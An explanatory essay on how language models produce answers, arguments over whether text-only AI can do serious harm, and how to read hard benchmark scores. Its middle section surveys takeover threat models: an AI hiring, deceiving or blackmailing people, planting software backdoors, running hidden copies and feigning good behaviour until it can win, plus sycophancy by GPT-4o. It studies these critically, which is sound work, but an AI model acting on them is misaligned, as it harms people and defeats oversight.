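# How well language models answer hard questions, whether text alone can carry risk, and how far embodied systems lag

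## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a neural network, which is a very large mathematical function. Training adjusts the numbers in this function, called weights, and the model's basic job is to predict how a text continues. Developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT and its competitors run on such models. These models now answer many questions that otherwise only specialists can, but robots that run on closely related networks still fail at household tasks. People who work on AI safety want to know whether the answers are good enough to matter and whether a system that only reads and writes text can do serious harm. They also want to know how fast robots will catch up, and in particular whether one network that learns from text, images and robot movements keeps improving as it gets larger.

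In 2022 text models wrote fluently but reasoned poorly. Google DeepMind's *A Generalist Agent* (2022) introduced Gato, a single network that could chat, caption images and stack blocks with a real robot arm. By late 2026 text models were solving research problems in mathematics. In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, Williamson (2026) found it hard not to see this change as a turning point for his subject.

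### How a language model produces an answer

A model reads and writes tokens, which are mostly pieces of words. In Williamson's example, the sentence "I've never tickled an echidna!" becomes ten tokens, with "tickled" split into two and "echidna" into three. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, recommends thinking of every prompt as a question about how a fragment of text might continue. After "The first person to walk on the Moon was", a good model assigns most of the probability to "Neil".

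The model outputs only this list of probabilities. A separate program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The program stops when it picks a special stop token, as *Ask ChatGPT* (2025) explains for lay readers. According to *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025), the program can always pick the most likely token, which produces stilted prose, or it can draw at random from the whole distribution or do something in between. Because the choice usually involves chance, the same model can get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

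Where do the probabilities come from? Training starts with random weights. An algorithm then feeds the network text, mostly from the internet, and nudges the weights so that the token that really came next gets a little more probability. The quantity it tries to lower is

$$-\sum_{i} \log p(t_i \mid t_1 \ldots t_{i-1}),$$

which adds up, over a text, how surprising each token was given the ones before it. A token that the model predicted with certainty adds nothing, and one that it gave a chance of one in a thousand adds about 6.9 (with natural logarithms). Williamson compares the result to a slightly lossy compression of the internet, insults and gibberish included. The useful product comes from a further stage, post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, lists the main techniques: developers train the model on examples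 from a chosen field, reward it for outputs that people prefer, and in mathematics and programming reward it for outputs that turn out to be correct.

Researchers disagree about whether any of this amounts to understanding. Shanahan argues that the bare model has no notion of truth, because nothing in it compares its words with the world. It puts Neil Armstrong on the Moon and Frodo in the Shire for the same reason, which is that both are likely continuations of the text. Williamson answers by hiding one symbol on a page of an algebraic geometry textbook. A reader who can follow the proof is nearly sure of the symbol, while one who can't has to guess, so he concludes that a system that predicts such symbols very well must have some sort of understanding. The two positions are closer than they look, since Shanahan is happy to say that a model "encodes" knowledge, as an encyclopedia does. Most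 questions about safety don't depend on who is right, because a working recipe for a poison is just as dangerous whether or not the model understood it.

Since about 2024, developers have also trained models to write out intermediate steps before the final answer. This text is called the chain of thought, and models that produce it are called reasoning models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without intermediate steps proposed a sugar cube and defended the choice line by line. A reasoning model tested a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against each clue and settled on the coffee bean. The extra text helps because everything the model has written so far is part of its input for the next token. The model can therefore build on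 a partial result or replace a bad candidate with a better one.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured the effect on a deliberately dull task. They gave each model a list that matched words with numbers, then named words one after another and asked for the running total. Without a chain of thought, the model DeepSeek-V3 failed within four steps. Its reasoning counterpart, R1, managed more than 100 in one go, and the reasoning version of GPT-5 more than 2,100. (All of these are models of 2025 or earlier.)

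A chat window is a thin layer over such a model. It adds the user's question to the text so far and displays the model's reply. The text often begins with a hidden introduction that presents it as a conversation with a helpful assistant. To build an agent, developers connect the model to tools, such as a web browser or a computer's command line. A program scans the model's output for commands, executes them and adds the results to the text. The model continues from there, perhaps for hours, with nobody reading along. Both use a text interface, a channel that carries only text in and out of the model, but an agent's output goes to a program that can execute commands in it instead of straight to a reader.

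### Three routes from an answer to an effect

Text on a screen can have effects only if it informs a person, persuades a person, or is executed by a program. The answer must meet different requirements in each case.

To inform someone who wants to repair a boiler or grow a pathogen, a model has to give the right answer once. How reliable it must be depends on who is asking. An expert who can spot the correct procedure among five wrong ones can ask six times. A beginner can't do this, and needs either a correct first answer or an easy way to find out that it's wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not exclude that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. A model's help should be compared with what the same person could do with a search engine and a library. Researchers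 call the difference uplift.

An answer has to be convincing to persuade, but it need not be true. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that in experiments AI-generated text can change people's beliefs as effectively as text by human writers, and it warns that users trust wrong answers when they are fluent and confident. An invented fact is therefore hard to score, because it fails on the informing route but may still succeed on the persuading route.

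To be of use to a program that executes it, an answer usually has to be right many times in a row. Booking a flight or breaking into a server takes dozens of commands, and one bad command can spoil the rest. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and nothing repairs an error, it gets through $t$ steps with probability $p^t$. Sinha and colleagues turn this round and ask how long a task can be before the chance of success falls to some level $s$:

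$$H_s \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

A model that is right on 90% of steps has an even chance of completing a task of about 7 steps. At 99% the task can be about 69 steps long, and at 99.9% about 693. Going from 99% to 99.9% would hardly change the score on an exam of single questions, but it lets an agent take on tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

Real systems violate the formula's assumptions and can do worse or better than it predicts. Step accuracy does not stay constant. When Sinha and colleagues planted errors in the record of a model's earlier turns, the model then made more errors of its own, although this did not happen with reasoning models. But agents can repair mistakes. When a program fails to run, for example, the model can use the error message to write a new version. Some harmful jobs also tolerate many failures. An agent that probes servers for a way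 in needs only one attempt to succeed, as long as nobody notices the failed ones.

The routes also combine, since an agent with an e-mail account can write to people. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that AI poses an extreme risk. The book's online supplement, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, adds that a system without a body could get people to act for it by paying, tricking or asking them.

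### What a robot has to do besides answer

An embodied system senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot arm. It can use much of the same technique as a language model. A token can stand for a patch of a camera image or for a number that sets the position of a joint, and the network predicts the next movement much as it would the next word. A vision-language-action model is a network of this kind that takes in images and an instruction and outputs movements.

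A robot's job is harder than answering questions in ways that have little to do with knowledge. A question in a chat window arrives complete, but a robot has to work out from pixels where the cup is and which way the handle points. A reasoning model can spend minutes on an answer, while a robot has a fraction of a second to react when a glass begins to tip. Physical mistakes can also be impossible to undo, as with a dropped egg, whereas a deleted file can usually be restored from a copy. Even a harmless slip may leave the robot in a position unlike any in its training, with the task still to finish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence from before December 2025, says the best systems of the time could follow a command like "clean the kitchen" in an unfamiliar but controlled room, but still could not handle odd-shaped objects and unexpected events.

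In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily reach adult level at checkers or intelligence tests, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, points out that machines could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, which people struggle to do in their heads, but didn't match people at drawing a box around each cat in a photograph, which people find easy, until the 2010s. Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has worked on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills are intricate and feel effortless, while abstract thought is recent and feels hard mainly because people are bad at it.

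In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A test would need a fair sample of all tasks, which the usual examples are not. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as playing tic-tac-toe, and many others seem to be hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Researchers find neither sort interesting, and when they leave these tasks out, the rest are bound to look like a paradox. He adds that computer vision was a standard example until deep learning solved object recognition around 2012, and he expects a similar advance could happen in robotics with little warning.

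This seems right as a warning against forecasts, but it doesn't contradict the narrower observation that machines do well at one thing and badly at another in a given year. That observation depends on measurement, and researchers mostly use benchmarks to measure text and robots.

### How to read a benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Its score is evidence about an ability, and the strength of that evidence depends on construct validity, which is whether doing well on the tasks supports the claim people want to make. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading conferences, found that practice in this area needs to improve. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the common shortcut of reporting a score on mathematics problems as if it were mathematical ability.

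If a test's questions were public before a model was trained, the training data may have included both the questions and the answers. This is usually called contamination, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most developers neither track nor disclose it. It also matters who wrote the test, because a company that writes its own chooses what to leave out.

It also matters who graded the answers. A program can check a number or run code, but it will miss anything it has no rule for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which an agent's code worked but still needed substantial human work on documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. Human experts catch more, but they are expensive, so the tests they grade have few questions.

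Low scores need to be interpreted as carefully as high ones. Results shift with the wording of the prompt and the time allowed for reasoning, so a failed test is weak evidence that a model cannot do something dangerous. Low scores also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still listed problems that require novel insight among those that most experts thought these systems could not solve.

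The number of attempts can matter more than anything else. Because of the random draws, evaluators often run a model several times on each task, and they can count the results in two opposite ways. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. For reliability, *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, proposed pass^k, the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed. On a task that a model gets right half the time, five attempts give

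$$\text{pass@5} = 1 - 0.5^5 \approx 97\%, \qquad \text{pass\^{}5} = 0.5^5 \approx 3\%.$$

The gap can be nearly as wide on real tests. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports results from twenty attempts by each model at each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once, the most of any model tested, but its estimated chance of solving a task in all twenty attempts was 17.60%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single attempts, with 58.31%, but second on solving a task all twenty times, with 46.89%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) interprets such a gap as a sign that a model can produce solutions but doesn't do so consistently, and notes that pass@k sets no limit on what the model might achieve after more training. Someone who can check each result and discard the failures, including an attacker, can get close to the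 93.89% success rate, while a firm that has Kimi-K3 do the same task unattended every day has to plan around the 17.60% chance of twenty successes in a row.

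## The argument that text alone can do harm

People who don't worry about AI often say that a program without a body can't do much. *Memetic Judo #2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out to answer them and first states their case. If nobody puts the system into a robot, it can act only in the digital world, and it would hardly turn against the people who keep its servers and power supply running. The opposing argument has four premises:

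1. People do much of what they do to the world by sending messages, writing code and making payments.
2. Someone who is good at this can hire people, deceive them, instruct them or break into computers, all from a distance.
3. A language model can be that good, and it has a channel to the outside.
4. A harmful purpose comes from somewhere: a user, a badly run institution or the model itself.

It follows that a model can do harm without a body. Defenders of the argument mostly give examples of what a person can do from a distance, and rarely lay out the reasoning this way.

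In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares cite crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. They write that a model with internet access can do anything a remote worker or hacker could do from a computer. Two of their examples required no planning by anyone. A language model brought hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that did not exist. And when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, which tended to flatter its users, so many of them demanded it back that some OpenAI researchers were surprised.

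*Memetic Judo #2* has a much longer list. Its imagined system matches human experts at programming, law, psychology and most other skills that need no hands, and it works faster than they do. It can also copy itself and has some goal that most people would resist. The author deliberately does not assume superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond any human's. Such a system could search public code for unknown security holes or plant a back door in free software under a false name. It could earn money, steal it or make it by trading, and spend it on people who would do physical work for it. Some of them would not know that they worked for a program, some would be blackmailed, and a few would want to do harm anyway.

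### The dictator who never fights

The post also gives a shorter argument, which it credits to Karl von Wendt. A dictator can't invade a country on his own, so if a system without a body could not change the world, neither could a dictator. Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) also uses the example of a dictator, Hitler, who took over a continent with oratory and a feel for people's prejudices. Alexander treats him as a lower bound on what a superhuman persuader could do. Alexander's lower bound for programmers is Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin, who became a multibillionaire after posting a design to an internet forum.

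These comparisons prove less than they seem to. A dictator's orders work because an army, a police force and a civil service already obey him. His example shows that words can direct such an apparatus, but not that words alone can acquire one. Nintil's essay *Set Sail For Fail?*, which takes AI risk seriously but finds many AI scenarios far-fetched, examines how Hitler gained power. He joined a small party and spoke to a country that was already furious about its position after the First World War, and he shared that fury. The essay argues that no amount of persuasion would have convinced the same country that paper clips were the only thing worth making. Nakamoto is also a doubtful lower bound, because many people have posted designs to forums and the example picks out the one whose post made a fortune.

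Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, fears that advanced AI systems could take over the world. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he calls their lack of a body "the best possible counterargument" to this fear, but replies that people already do many things for others they have never met. Contractors and delivery drivers take instructions from strangers every day and need only a payment to do so. This supports the premise about acting from a distance, at least for ordinary jobs. A stranger who will deliver a parcel may still refuse to help with something that looks like a crime, unless someone has split the work into parts that each look innocent.

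### A system that only answers questions

If the danger lies in messages, code and payments, an obvious precaution is to let the system only answer questions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system an oracle in his book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 15*, notes for a reading group on the book, explains how he contrasts it with two other designs. A genie carries out a command and waits for the next one, and a sovereign acts on its own, possibly towards long-range objectives. A pocket calculator is a narrow oracle. In these terms, a plain chat window is close to an oracle, and an agent is at least a genie.

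Bostrom saw that an oracle can do harm even when it works as intended, if its owner asks it for harmful things. He also thought that anyone able to build a good oracle could probably build a generally capable system. Nintil considers oracles a lesser problem than agents but also expects that people could turn an oracle into an agent without much difficulty. Developers have already turned language models into agents.

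Even if the developers resist this temptation and seal the system off perfectly, it still affects the world through its answers. The *Superintelligence FAQ* imagines a superintelligence in an airtight chamber deep in a cave, with only security experts to talk to. If they ask it for a cancer cure and inject the chemical it names into millions of people, its isolation doesn't protect those people. If they never use its answers, the system is safe but useless. Honest answers can also have side effects. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) points out that a prediction can change the outcome it describes, as when a forecast of a bank run leads people to withdraw their money. The paper also cites a 2012 argument by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom that isolation doesn't guarantee much if the system is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its users don't share.

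*Superintelligence 15* quotes an old argument by Yudkowsky that an oracle must have goals. To give superhuman answers, a system has to choose what to learn and pick out one answer among countless possible ones, and he counts this as pursuing a goal. A model that has only learned to predict text doesn't fit this description well, but the fit improves once developers reward a model for reaching correct solutions. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues nonetheless think an oracle without goals is worth building. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* describes their "Scientist AI" as combining a world model, which generates theories to explain data, with a second component that answers questions.

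People might also benefit from an oracle they don't trust if they can check its advice. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) proposes a way to measure this. Each player gets advice from a chess program that aims either to help the player win or to make the player lose. The player knows how likely each kind of program is but not which one is giving the advice, and the harmful kind is likely enough that ignoring all the advice works better than following all of it. A player who can judge the suggested moves may do better still by following the good ones and rejecting the traps. The experimenters could widen the gap in skill, lengthen the messages or allow questions to see when the advice stops being useful. The paper describes the oracle approach as "only moderately promising" and likely to work for a short time at best.

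### Harm without aims

The argument applies even to a model with no aims of its own, because a person can supply them. Stuxnet, malicious software that became known in 2010, had no aims either, but it destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges as the people behind it had planned. Amodei considers the two cases separately, imagining advanced AI as a country full of geniuses. He first asks whether the country is hostile. He then supposes that it does whatever it is told, like a country of mercenaries, and asks what terrorists or a dictator might do with it.

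An institution can also do harm without anyone intending it. Yudkowsky and Soares think companies might put AI systems in charge of fleets of robots. A more ordinary example is a bank that lets a program recommend which loans to approve and never checks whether the recommendations are fair.

This version requires less capable technology, so it could come true sooner. It could also happen even if models never develop dangerous aims. Amodei rejects the claim that training will inevitably make them seek power. He thinks a vague argument about incentives has been mistaken for proof. But human direction has limits. One person can supervise only so many systems step by step, and accomplices have to talk to each other and buy things, which leaves evidence for the police to find.

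### Objections and replies

Carrying out a procedure takes more than written instructions. Someone has to obtain the materials, wait for the culture to grow and notice when it has gone wrong, and much of this skill is learned by practice and hard to put into words. Nintil quotes a scenario of Yudkowsky's in which a system e-mails DNA sequences to firms that make proteins to order, and persuades someone to mix the proteins in a beaker. Tiny machines that copy themselves then carry out the rest of the plan. Nintil rules out such machines as science fiction, and without them the scenario gives no way for the proteins to do harm. Anything on a large scale would need a laboratory, staff, equipment and probably permits.

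The usual reply is that hired people bring their own hands and skill. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory, and Amodei notes that a model could run laboratory equipment through a computer. This reduces the problem, but somebody still has to recruit trained assistants who don't understand what they are making, or don't mind. *Memetic Judo #2*, discussing systems at the level of human experts, lists robot-building and biological weapons among its more speculative strategies because they would probably need research facilities with human workers. Amodei also imagines systems that work at 10 to 100 times human speed, but he allows that the response time of the physical world may hold them back. Only trials with people can settle how far written instructions can replace practice.

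Another objection is that people would fight back. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, Davis (2014) complains that Bostrom treats great intelligence as virtual omnipotence, enough to outwit eight billion people united against being enslaved. Davis, a computer scientist, would give every machine an off switch it can't reach and leave the power grid and nuclear weapons to conventional programs whose behaviour people understand very well.

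Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* replies with numbers instead of genius. Training a system takes far more computation than running it, so the computers that trained it can afterwards run many copies at once:

$$\text{copies} \approx \frac{\text{computation for training}}{\text{computation to run one copy for a year}} \times \frac{1\ \text{year}}{\text{running time}}.$$

The essay estimates that if a system matched a human remote worker in about 2036, several hundred million copies could run for a year each, equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. Human allies could rent servers for them, so the authorities would not know which machines to switch off. The copies could also behave well until they had a real chance of winning, much as rebels avoid hopeless attacks before a civil war. The essay assumes for the sake of argument that the systems coordinate against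 humanity. Its argument depends heavily on this assumption, because copies that each followed a different customer's instructions would not act as a single force.

The copies would also need somewhere to run. Nintil points out that GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion weights, needs about 350 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per weight. A home computer can't hold that, so copies of a large model would have to run in big data centres, whose owners guard them fairly well. Reviewers of the essay objected that compression can make models smaller. They also cited a simulation in which training over the internet on machines in several cities was only 1.3 to 3.5 times slower. The author conceded some of this but still thought that securing the right data centres would solve most of the problem.

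Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat*, a 2023 essay from the Applied Ethics Center at UMass Boston, argues that AI systems can neither plan such schemes nor reach enough critical infrastructure on their own to carry them out. The claim about planning is out of date, since developers now run agents on tasks that take hours. Attackers who lack access can gain it by breaking in, and Nintil lists cases in which people did so from a keyboard. One group entered the credit agency Equifax through a flaw in a complaint form and reached the data of 147 million people. Others shut down an American oil pipeline until the operator paid $5 million.

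The most sensitive systems have no internet connection, which makes them harder for a model to reach. Stuxnet got into such a system only because malware can travel on USB drives that careless staff plug in. When the Nintil piece was written, nobody had shown how to take over an isolated computer without that kind of help. A model would therefore need to persuade or trick someone on site into helping it.

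Finally, each increase in intelligence may help less than the last. Intelligence doesn't help anyone predict the toss of a fair coin, and Nintil argues that much of society is similarly noisy. The essay mocks a scenario in which an AI starts a civil war in Brazil by throwing cupcakes at a puppy, having foreseen the chain of accidents that would follow. Davis adds that a superintelligence might compare to people as an elephant does to a mouse, with a much bigger brain but no corresponding power. He also writes that even a machine that runs ten times as fast only saves time, because the slower one would reach the same result in ten times as long.

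In a contest, however, the slower side can't wait. Nintil quotes the writer Gwern on how much small advantages matter when people compete, with the example that an extra 1% a year on investments is worth a billionaire's fortune. Nintil accepts diminishing returns but is still worried, and imagines a company like Google whose employees share thoughts directly, remember as much as they like and think 100 times as fast. Given enough time, Nintil believes, such a company could threaten humanity without inventing radically new technology or persuading people better than the best con artists do. The objection therefore counts much more against plans that depend on exact prediction or persuasion than against plans that depend on speed and coordination.

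### From harm to catastrophe

Critics of the argument mostly grant that these systems can do harm, but they disagree about how much. The Scientific American essay mentions criminals who use cloned voices in scams and heists. It calls such things big problems but "hardly cataclysmic", and compares them with the almost 7 million deaths from COVID-19. The claim that these systems can do harm needs different support from the claim that the harm could be cataclysmic.

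For harm, any one of the methods will do. When critics reject an entry on its list, *Memetic Judo #2* answers that the argument doesn't need every entry to be realistic, and for this purpose the answer is right. Take ten independent methods, each with an invented 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%.$$

A catastrophe takes several steps in a row. Someone has to get money, recruit people, produce something dangerous, escape notice while doing so and then overcome the response. If each of these five steps has an 80% chance of success given the ones before it, the whole plan has a chance of

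$$0.8^5 \approx 33\%.$$

Both figures are rough, partly because a system can retry failed steps until somebody notices. Still, a long list of methods is good evidence for the first claim and rather weak evidence for the second. *Memetic Judo #2* goes well beyond what its list can support when it concludes that if a hostile system of the kind it describes leaked onto the internet and nobody contained it instantly, people should generally assume they had lost for good.

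People have had most of these methods for a long time without wiping out humanity, which is some evidence against a catastrophe. The post replies that very few people want to wipe out humanity or pursue any goal to such extremes, and that matching its imagined system would take a large team of experts in perfect agreement, which probably doesn't exist. This reply is fair if the system really has such a goal. It is weaker when an ordinary criminal is using a model, because the criminal usually wants money and needs society to survive in order to spend it.

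### What experiments can check

Researchers can test most of the premises, including two that only the claim about catastrophe needs.

| Premise | A possible test | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Much of what people do passes through messages, code and payments | Give skilled people real projects to complete from a computer alone | Most projects stall until someone turns up in person |
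| A good writer can get strangers to act, or can break in | Let professionals try this on consenting organisations | Staff check who is writing, and the professionals get nowhere |
| A model writes well enough | Compare people who have the model with people who have only a search engine, and give agents practice networks to attack | The model adds nothing, even with good tools and many attempts |
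| A harmful purpose comes from somewhere | Press models with harmful requests, and watch agents on harmless tasks | Models refuse under sustained pressure, and no agent starts anything harmful |
| Written help can replace practical skill (for catastrophe) | Have novices carry out safe laboratory work with and without a model | Both groups fail at the same steps |
| Defenders react too late (for catastrophe) | Run exercises in which one team attacks and another defends | The defenders usually notice early and stop the attack |

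These tests can prove that a break-in is possible, but not that it is impossible, however many attempts fail. Amodei adds that models can behave differently in different circumstances, so good behaviour in a test doesn't guarantee the same afterwards. The premise about defenders is the hardest to check, because an exercise can include a company or a power station but not a whole society that has had time to prepare.

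## Exams of expert questions and open problems

A language model's answers can't help or harm people much if they are bad, and the easiest way to find out how good they are is to give the model an exam. Ordinary exams are now too easy. Models get more than 90% right on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 school, university and professional subjects, as the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Researchers have therefore written much harder exams. The best known are GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierMath and the ARC-AGI series. Some researchers have also given models problems that nobody has solved.

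### Four exams and their scores

GPQA stands for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A". In 2023 David Rein and colleagues hired people who had a doctorate in biology, physics or chemistry, or were working towards one, to write multiple-choice questions that a clever outsider shouldn't be able to answer with a search engine. When they tested the questions, other experts in the same field got 65% right. Well-educated people from other fields got 34%, although they had full access to the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing gives 25%. GPT-4, the best model of the time, scored 39% on the main set. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 questions that, roughly speaking, the experts agreed on and most outsiders got wrong. By the end of 2025 several models had passed 90% on Diamond. The testing company Artificial Analysis now lists it among the "legacy" evaluations in its *Intelligence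 Benchmarking*.

Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE, covers far more subjects. Specialists around the world contributed its 2,500 questions, which range from mathematics to the humanities. They are multiple-choice or short-answer, and each has a clear answer that is easy to check but hard to find quickly online, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. Before accepting a question, the organisers tried it on leading models and rejected it if the models did well. The best scores at launch in January 2025 were below 10%, but rejecting those questions made the models look worse than they were. Nobody knows enough fields to sit the whole exam, so there is no human score to compare with.

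Epoch AI, a research institute, launched FrontierMath in 2024 with problems by more than 60 mathematicians. Every answer is a number or another object that a program can check, and is meant to be hard to guess. The hardest part, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems, and the best model then solved about 5% of them. Epoch also organised a contest in 2025 in which eight teams of mathematicians and students tried 23 problems from the tiers below Tier 4. The average team solved 19%, and all the teams together solved about 35%. On a corrected version of Tier 4, The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives 88% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and about 75% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% for the model of that name, which leaves newer models almost no room to improve.

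The ARC-AGI puzzles, by contrast, are meant to be easy for people. The computer scientist François Chollet designed the first version in 2019. A test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Two people who tried the first version's private tasks scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report by the foundation that runs the tests. For ARC-AGI-2, two to ten untrained members of the public attempted each task, and the final set contains only tasks that at least two people solved. A typical person would score below the 100% sometimes given as the human score, because that figure counts a task as solved even if only two out of ten people solved it.

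ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with small turn-based games that have no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The highest launch score listed in NBot's *What are the top scores on ARC-AGI-3 benchmark?* (2026) is 0.37%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The same three models scored between 93.8% and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. IntuitionLabs found no system above 5% on that benchmark's public leaderboards in early 2025.

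### Faulty questions

An exam with a wrong answer key marks correct answers as mistakes. In June 2026 Epoch published the corrected version of FrontierMath, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Suppose that a share $f$ of the keys is wrong. If a model can really solve a fraction $p$ of the problems, and its answer agrees with a wrong key with probability $g$, its score will be about

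$$(1-f)\,p + f g.$$

When answers are hard to guess, $g$ is close to zero, and even a perfect solver can't score above $1-f$. If half of the errors that Epoch corrected had caused right answers to be marked wrong, the maximum score on the whole exam would have been 79%.

This makes scores from before and after the correction hard to compare. The Decoder contrasts Fable 5's 88% with the older Claude Opus 4.5, which was still below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026. The corrected version didn't exist then, so the two models were tested on different versions. Even if all 42% of the problems had wrong answer keys and Tier 4 was as faulty as the rest, Opus 4.5 would have been able to solve at most $0.10/0.58$, or about 17%, of the problems. The corrections can't explain the rest of the rise, so most of the improvement looks real.

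Errors in an exam's answer key can also reveal that a model has learned the key, whether or not anyone meant to cheat. FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory, checked HLE's chemistry and biology questions in 2025 and estimated that published research contradicts about 29% of the answers. A model that knew chemistry and biology should be marked wrong on most of the questions with contradicted answers. If it scored 95% across the whole set, it would most likely have learned the answer key.

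The size of an exam also matters. Tier 4 has 43 problems, so each is worth more than two percentage points, and the 13-point gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 amounts to five or six problems.

### Questions seen in training

To avoid contamination, developers can search the training text for exact copies of an exam, but they will easily miss a translated question or a forum thread about one. A model with web access might also look up the answer during the exam. Rein and colleagues put GPQA in a password-protected file and added a unique string of characters to help developers find and remove stray copies, though the string only helps if developers want to remove them.

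Even unpublished questions may reach a developer. Epoch acknowledged in January 2025 that OpenAI had paid for the original FrontierMath problems and had access to most of them, with solutions. OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, and Epoch withheld some problems as a check. The arrangement is awkward because OpenAI cites the exam when it launches models. It doesn't explain Fable 5's score of 88%, though, because Anthropic had no such access, as far as anyone has disclosed.

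A model can also learn the style of an exam without training on its questions. Language models receive ARC-AGI puzzles as grids of numbers, each standing for a colour. In late 2025 ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 named the right colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither colours nor ARC-AGI. Its training data evidently included many ARC puzzles, though not necessarily the ones in the test.

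### The software around the model

On ARC-AGI-3, scores have depended as much on the harness, the software that connects a model to the games, as on the choice of model. A game can last hundreds of moves, and from one request to the next a model retains only what the harness passes back to it.

OpenAI credited GPT-5.6 Sol with a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem in the mathematics of networks. In July 2026 the company was puzzled that the same model made almost no progress in the ARC-AGI-3 games, which ordinary people can finish. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the poor performance to the official harness. The model's score tripled when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and compress long conversations. It solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the leaderboard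 had got past the first.

Is this a legitimate correction or a way to flatter the model? Chollet drew the line at software that somebody built for the exam or that contains knowledge about its format, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports. He accepted general settings that every customer can use. ARC Prize now runs two harnesses. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the hidden reasoning and compresses old material. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for GPT-6 Astra at each setting for how much the model reasons:

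| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best results in the two columns, 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, both belong to Astra and came out on the same day. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did far better in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with the maximum. TNW also corrected its own launch coverage, which had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the comparison would have given most readers an exaggerated idea of the progress between the two models. On the Standard harness alone, Astra's 62.7% is still a very large jump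 from Sol's 7.8%.

The newest scores need the same caution. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the Provider Adapter but 70.3% with the Standard harness, according to an ARC Prize announcement quoted in the AI newsletter thezvi. The Standard harness is better for comparing models because it treats them alike. The Provider Adapter is more relevant to what a capable user could do with a model, since such a user would pick the best software available. Outsiders may do better still. A system called Tycho had already reached 100% on the public games in July by building and testing a small program that simulated each game, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. But its builders could study those games, so the result isn't comparable with a score on hidden ones.

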